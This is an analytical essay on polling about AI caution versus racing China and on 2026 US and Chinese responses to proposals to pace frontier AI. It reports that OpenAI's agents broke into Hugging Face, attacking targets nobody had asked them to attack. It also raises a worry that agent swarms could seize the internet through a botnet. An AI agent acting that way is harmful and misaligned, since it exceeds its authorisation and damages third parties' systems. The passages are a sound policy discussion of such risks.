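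*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a forum post, describes a newer experiment in which some participants read about a crisis where their national security team unanimously recommended a military strike against a possible existential threat. Of these participants, 38% authorised the strike. Yet these participants as a whole were more optimistic about diplomacy than the control group. They put the chance of a US–China agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI at 48%, compared with 39% in the control group. The overall result only just reached statistical significance, and it concerns what people expect governments to do, which may differ from what they would support.

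The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented 1,202 adults with arguments for and against a treaty banning weapons that can use AI to fire on targets without human control, then asked whether they favored it (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The arguments against the treaty included the claim that American restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, but 74% favored the treaty, including about three-quarters of each party.

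If a poll had asked only whether the argument about enemies was convincing, the public would have seemed to oppose the treaty. People can accept that restraint carries a strategic disadvantage and still think it is worthwhile. But support for the treaty had fallen from 81% in 2024, and we can't tell from the survey whether fear of rivals was the reason.

### How important is it to lead?

In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% of 2,000 Americans rated US leadership in AI development and use at 10 on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

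The two figures don't show whether enthusiasm grew or fell. The 37% is the share who chose RAND's highest score, whereas the 43% combines Pew's top two answers. Only 22% chose Pew's top answer, "extremely important", according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). Even the top answers aren't directly comparable, because RAND offered eleven numbers and Pew offered five phrases, and someone who would choose a 10 may hesitate to call anything "extremely important".

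The survey results are more alike when they include milder support. In RAND's survey, 72% gave a score of at least 6. In Pew's, 77% thought leading was at least somewhat important. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Roughly three-quarters of Americans want the country to lead, but less than half feel strongly about it.

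One weakness of ratings like these is that people can call everything important. For *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults in September 2026 to rate several aims for the government's AI policy. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Slightly under half said so of competing with China, close to Pew's 43%. The ranking suggests that China is not most people's main concern, though it doesn't show what they would give up to stay ahead.

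AP-NORC also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Some of that 64% may want everyone to slow down but oppose slowing down alone, and the question did not separate the two views.

### When people have to choose

A forced choice makes people give something up, but the result depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of voters chose to ban data centres from their area when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules. Only 38% chose the same ban when the alternative was data centres with safety and security requirements.

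Pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and competition in several ways. A 2025 question reported by Vigers and Lall did not mention other countries, but a Fox News question from December 2025 mentioned China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between competition and help for workers (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, the AI Policy Institute asked about a "decisive advantage".

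| Date | Cautious option | Competitive option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Use America's lead to stop any country building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% |
| 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
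| December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Develop AI rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| March 2026 | Help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits tech companies' profits | Help American companies outcompete the world, even if they profit while eliminating jobs | 58% to 20% |

Caution was the more popular choice every time, but the questions do not all test the same thing. In the March 2026 question, people chose between struggling workers and companies that profit from firing them. Someone very concerned about China could easily choose the workers. In the December 2025 question, careful development had no stated downside, so voters could choose it and assume that America would stay ahead anyway.

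*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even when the question warned that these could give China the lead. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it. A March 2025 survey by the same company found majority support both for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

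The Politico Poll of September 2026 was less encouraging for supporters of a slowdown. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were still split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind. This is some of the best polling evidence that fear of losing makes people less willing to accept a slowdown, because many respondents must have been weighing that fear against a danger they took seriously.

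Different wording may explain much of the contrast with Change Research's result. "Stricter rules" sounds sensible, and people may doubt that rules would slow anything down. It is harder to imagine "slowing down" without losing something. To measure the effect of bringing up China, Politico would have needed to ask a random half of its respondents about slowing down without mentioning the possibility of falling behind.

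None of these questions specifies how big the sacrifice would be. A voter might accept a safety test that delays each new model by a month but reject a two-year halt while Chinese laboratories carry on. Either policy could count as slower development, so a government cannot infer from an 80% majority for caution how long a delay the public would support.

Many people probably haven't thought about these details. Blue Rose Research found in January 2026 that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. People who haven't thought much about an issue are more likely to be influenced by how a survey question is worded.

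### Who paid for the poll

Several of these pollsters or their sponsors want a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute, for example, advocates a more cautious approach to AI. Its June 2026 survey found between 59% and 78% support for government oversight, depending on the question. The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation, and few politicians would defend having no regulation. A campaigner can truthfully quote the 78%, but the 59% support for national security testing may be a better guide to how a specific law would fare.

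Blue Rose Research, which tests political videos for how much they increase support for Democrats, found that voters preferred protecting workers to outcompeting the world. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens. That title compares the popularity of separate ideas. If 90% like guardrails and 80% want to beat China, most people like both, and the ten-point gap does not show which they would choose.

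However, sponsorship can't explain the general preference for caution. Gallup conducted its survey with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which has no obvious interest in making caution look popular. Yet 80% of respondents favoured keeping safety rules, as large a majority as any that the more cautious sponsors found when they offered a similar choice. Since 79% of the same sample wanted America to have the most advanced AI, at least 59% must have wanted both. A sponsor could give very different impressions of the same people by publicising only the 80% or only the 79%.

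### Party and age

Republicans care more than Democrats about leading in AI. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Republicans are also less worried about speed, but 54% still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats.

The parties are much closer on many safety measures. The AI Policy Institute found that 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The gap was wider for controls on exporting AI to adversaries, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. This fits the idea that competition with China divides the parties more than safety does. AP-NORC's 22-point gap on speed fits less well because the question did not mention China. But President Trump had by then publicly opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would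 benefit, and some of his supporters may have had that argument in mind.

Older people are more likely than younger people to worry about AI and to strongly value American leadership, two attitudes that politicians often treat as opposites. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over strongly valued American leadership, compared with 26% of adults under 30.

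Which generation looks more cautious depends on the question. When a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between careful development and staying ahead of countries like China, those under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to prefer careful development. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether government review of the most capable models should be compulsory or voluntary, 50% of voters under 35 chose compulsory, compared with 65% of all voters. Mentioning China may push older voters towards speed more than younger ones, though the two polls also differed in other ways.

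### Leading and taking everything

RAND asked survey respondents how important American leadership in AI was, not what would happen to the country that came second. It concluded that the public's answer to whether AI is a "must-win domain" was "a resounding yes", but people can want their country to lead without expecting the leader to dominate everyone else.

RAND's own results give a reason to doubt that most people had the stronger belief in mind. Respondents who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND accounted for age, sex and education, but they were no more worried about China leading. Anyone who had accepted the argument for a decisive strategic advantage should have been more worried about China too, because in that argument a rival's victory is the disaster. RAND suggests that the familiar respondents saw AI as an opportunity, and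 that worries about Chinese leadership come from people's general view of China. However, its measure of familiarity covered products such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, so it does not show whether respondents knew Nick Bostrom's arguments.

Americans' beliefs about who is ahead in AI are also hard to reconcile with a widespread fear that the leader takes everything. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% weren't sure. The share who considered American leadership very important was 43%, and it should have been higher if most people suspected that China was leading and expected the leader to dominate the world.

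This impression of China is not new. In the 2019 survey, 53% of the people who rated China's AI research put it above average or best in the world, compared with 46% of those who rated America's. Zhang and Dafoe thought news stories about China catching up might be responsible. If so, the race narrative may have convinced many Americans that they have a formidable rival, but not that the contest has a final winner.

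The 2024 question about a "decisive advantage" comes closest to testing the belief itself, and only 23% wanted to race for one. But the question was about what America should do, not what voters expected to happen. The more popular option would also work only if the United States could use its lead to stop every other country from building powerful AI, which would take extraordinary power. A voter who chose it may have believed in a decisive advantage and preferred to use it for safety.

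Pollsters could ask people how likely it is that a country that builds AI far more capable than anyone else's would still be ahead ten years later. They could also tell some people that rivals would catch up within a year and others that the lead would be permanent, then ask both groups whether they would accept a six-month delay for safety testing. The difference between the groups would show how much the belief affects what people will accept.

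### Seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to compare invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. Because these features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

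Safety mattered most to respondents overall, who chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The preference was especially strong in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but too slightly to rule out chance. Support for regulating AI was nonetheless higher in China, the United Kingdom and the United States than in the other four countries.

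Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international regulation to national regulation. In the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position, as they do in trade and environmental politics. People in a leading country may well think it has more to lose from shared rules. But Chinese respondents may also trust their own government more than foreign ones, or expect Western countries to write the international rules. The proposals did not mention a race or the danger of falling behind, so the results can't show that either public believes the winner takes all.

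Americans' answers may also depend on which countries they imagine working with. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies, and 14% alone. But America's New Majority Project found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI development. That distrust could make people reject a treaty with China even if they thought coming second in AI was safe.

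Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others, though they still preferred safety to innovation. Senior officials and technology executives mostly come from this group, so they may find the case for speed more persuasive than the public does. The survey covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, where one might expect fear of a rival to weaken it most.

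## Does fear of losing stop governments from accepting slowdowns or agreements?

Fear of losing to China helped turn US leaders against an AI slowdown in 2026, but it did not stop them from negotiating with China about AI. In mid-September, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown. Less than two weeks later, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, without slowing either country's AI progress.

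The debate that year is an unusually good test because the heads of leading AI companies were among those asking for the slowdown, and officials could not easily dismiss them as not understanding the technology.

### What AI developers asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They warned that automated AI research might improve AI faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. They wrote that without such tools, every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

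This is testimony from inside the industry that competition discourages caution. It is weaker evidence that companies believe the winner will take all, since a company may only fear losing next year's customers.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him the industry must slow down. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

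Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second needs the government's help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

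Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, agreed too.

Anthropic wanted its rivals to join in because, according to a company statement, a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes the statement. If Anthropic should not pause alone because OpenAI would take the lead, an American official can use the same reasoning to argue that the United States should not pause alone because China would take the lead.

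### How Washington replied

Reporters asked Trump about the proposal the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He conceded that guardrails were possible but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things that "won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help with the risks (ABC News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Another of his answers appears in the title of Chitwood (2026), *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*.

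Trump gave more than one reason for not slowing down. Someone who thinks the dangers won't happen would see no need to slow down even if China had no AI industry. Trump had dismissed fears of extinction two days before Amodei's essay came out, so he probably would have been hard to persuade in any case.

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Yet he also wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and called for one big meeting with industry leaders. His fear of losing led him to oppose a moratorium and emergency legislation, but he remained open to rules that the companies helped to write.

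Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to describing a decisive prize. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). Four days before Amodei's essay, he told an audience at a Breitbart event that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). None of the main policy documents of 2021 to 2025 went that far. But a remark at a media event commits a government to less than a policy does, and in the quoted remarks Bessent doesn't explain how a Chinese lead would become power over everyone else.

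Eight days after the Breitbart event, the Axios report *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described Bessent as open to discussing "shared risks" with China. In early October he criticised "alarmism" about AI but accepted that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026). If he meant what he said at the Breitbart event, he wanted to talk to China even though he thought losing would be a catastrophe.

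David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead". If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he wrote, he supported their decision to slow down, but they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they were partly worried about lawsuits, since their companies could be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

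Sacks would hardly have encouraged America's leading laboratories to give up some of their lead if he had thought that being a few months ahead would decide the future of the world. He may have doubted that they would do it, but his answer also fits his view that winning means having the world run on American technology. He was right that each company could slow down by itself, but he did not address the harder problem of a joint slowdown, which was the reason for the antitrust waiver.

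### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments had begun discussing AI months before Amodei's essay. Trump and Xi agreed to launch official talks when Trump visited China in May. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting planned for September as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration.

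Some American policy groups hoped the U.S.-China dialogue would cover a slowdown. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes that case in its title. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, recommended that the two governments write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

The leaders agreed to much less at their three-day summit in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. A dialogue on AI was scheduled for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

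A channel for the US and Chinese governments to tell each other about AI incidents could be useful. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack by the US government, and a quick, credible explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation.

But the channel does not limit what either country may build, so even a government that believes the winner takes everything can accept it. The summit is therefore good evidence that countries can negotiate while fearing they will lose, but not that either would accept a limit on its progress. Trump and Xi also had other reasons to want a friendly meeting. They extended a trade truce, and the White House announced Chinese purchases of American coal.

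*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. The White House said the two had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This may simply be a new name for AI, so it isn't clear evidence that either leader expects machines far more capable than people, and later White House documents that mention "super intelligence" may just mean AI.

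According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. So an administration that had rejected a slowdown was willing to encourage closer inspection of AI companies. Evaluators don't necessarily delay a model, so officials who fear losing to China have less reason to object to them.

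### Amodei's second essay and its limits

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

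Anthropic began following parts of this plan without waiting for a law. It adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by about six weeks.

Even so, Amodei rejects a pause, calling stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The first reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His other reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Fear of losing is only part of his case against a pause, but it limits how long a slowdown he can support, because he thinks democracies have to stay ahead throughout. Anthropic had also argued this in its essay about 2028.

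Amodei argues, in answer to the objection about China, that America's advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the country has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and lists the three bills Amodei supports to hold China back: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

In September, Bauschard (2026) had already argued in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Anyone claiming this danger would have to explain which capabilities matter, how large a lead China would need, how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy, engineers and alliances would matter so little. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Yet he agrees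 with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. His objection was not about losing to China, and it has some basis because expensive rules can protect established companies.

But the plan fits poorly with Sacks's earlier theory about lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection from liability would ask Congress to shield anyone who followed the new rules. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead argues that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from claims for harm, and that states should mostly be free to adopt stricter rules.

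### A lead of months and a problem of years

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a slowdown inside the United States cannot last long enough to make the risk from AI very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that this would probably take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long", so Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China.

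The group's model roughly estimates how much time the new measures would gain. Its estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods assume that companies keep applying the waiting periods as progress accelerates.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days for all companies | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
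| Anthropic's waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because the company's research continues during the delay.

American companies would probably stay ahead despite any of these delays. If Chinese models still trail American ones by seven months, the average that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026, a two-month delay would leave a lead of five months. But in his September essay Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on safety. A one-year delay would put China five months ahead if its laboratories kept up their previous pace.

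An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American models. If each month of American delay set China back half a month, a seven-month lead would last 14 months, and a one-year delay would leave the United States one month ahead. Tighter chip controls could make the lead last longer. Even on these generous assumptions, it would run out long before the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

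Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, so a slowdown that fits within America's lead may be enough. Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI's help. If he is right, a slowdown short enough to preserve America's lead would not give developers enough time to solve the problem.

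The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, the group thinks the United States should resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Even people who want a pause would therefore end it for fear of losing if diplomacy failed, whereas Amodei uses that fear as a reason not to pause in the first place.

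### How the plan looks from China

Chinese commentators were suspicious of American motives before either of Amodei's essays appeared. In July, Asia Times (2026) described state media and commentators who thought the United States wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. The commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further.

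Some in China were less wary. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presents the May meeting as a step towards a more pragmatic discussion of AI.

Amodei's plan gave the suspicious commentators more reason for suspicion, because it asks for cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official could reasonably see a proposal in which the leading country asks everyone to slow down, keeps the best chips for itself and its allies, and expects to stay ahead. That would look like containment even if Amodei's fears about safety were sincere. Qing Yuan's complaint in *Qiushi* that export controls have damaged trust also applies to the plan, though it was not a response to Amodei.

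By lengthening America's lead, the chip controls make a domestic slowdown less risky, but they also give China less reason to sign an agreement, since it would be accepting limits from a country that was still trying to hold it back. Washington could offer to relax some controls in exchange for limits on both sides. But someone who believes the winner of the AI race will gain a decisive advantage would consider this dangerous, because China would keep the chips if it later broke the agreement.

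### Other reasons to refuse

Money could also explain Trump's warnings about China. In November, he praised the "riches" that AI was bringing, despite growing grassroots opposition, as Porter (2026) reported in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*. He has often aimed his warnings at people who want to restrict data centres, and a president who wants the investment has reason to give such warnings whether or not he expects the winner to take everything.

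Commercial motives can also favor a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the industry and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Karpf accepts that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but he does not think the companies in it should police themselves.

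Dislike of regulation may also explain why governments resist slowdowns. Opponents of SB 1047 were already warning about China in 2024, even though the bill proposed a testing rule, not a slowdown. Sacks was willing to let companies delay their own models but objected when Amodei proposed a law, which suggests he minded the law more than the delay.

These motives are easier to tell apart if one asks how a person with each would respond to different offers.

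| Main reason for refusing | The United States slows alone | Both countries slow, with reliable inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing to China | Refuses | Could accept |
| Doubt that AI is dangerous | Refuses | Refuses |
| Desire for investment and revenue | Refuses | Probably refuses |
| Dislike of regulation | Accepts only voluntary delays | Probably refuses |

People usually have several motives at once. Only the second offer would distinguish fear of losing from the other motives, and neither government made it to the other at the September summit. Trump and Johnson both mentioned China when reporters asked them about slowing down, so the fear probably mattered. It is unclear how much, because a politician with any of the other motives could have given the same answer.

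### What verification would change

A government that fears losing will want proof that its rival has slowed down too. Rivals have given each other similar proof before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, and each let the other's inspectors check that it had done so.

Inspectors have to catch cheating before the cheater gains a lead that matters, but they don't have to make cheating impossible. Suppose two countries with equally good AI agree to develop it at a fraction *s* of full speed, and one secretly continues at full speed for *d* months before the other finds out. The cheater gains a lead equal to (1 − *s*) × *d* months of full-speed progress. If the agreed pace is half speed, two months of cheating produces a one-month lead, and a year produces a six-month lead.

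How quickly inspectors must discover cheating depends on how large a lead a government believes is decisive. A government that thinks a three-month lead is decisive could accept the half-speed agreement if inspectors would discover cheating within six months. If it thought a one-month lead was enough, inspectors would have to discover cheating within two months. A complete pause requires faster detection than a mild slowdown, because a cheater gains a full month for every month it stays hidden. Under an agreement that limited development to 80% of full speed, a cheater would need 15 months to gain three.

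This calculation assumes that the cheater can work at full speed in secret. That is probably too pessimistic, since frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips. It also assumes that the honest country can return to full speed at once. If that country had closed data centres or lost its researchers, it would need earlier warning.

What inspectors would check depends on the agreement. Satellites can find a large data centre, but their images don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A waiting period is especially hard to check from outside, because a company could use its newest model in research without releasing it. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research. Inspectors could at least try to measure computing power, whereas the two governments would argue about what a rule blocking "unacceptable" risks covers.

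Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem within companies. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They could tell the US government whether American laboratories were keeping their promises, but Beijing would have little reason to trust them, and Washington would have the same doubts about evaluators chosen by China. IFP suggests that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical means of verification, which could give both sides methods they trust before they have an agreement to check.

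Inspections would also expose secrets. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report on Anthropic's research because it could have helped competitors, even though it had invited METR to do the evaluation. A Chinese inspector with the same access might learn enough to shorten America's lead, and an American inspector in China might learn which companies to target with new export controls. The more strongly a government believes that a small lead decides everything, the more it needs inspections, but it also has more reason to limit what inspectors see.
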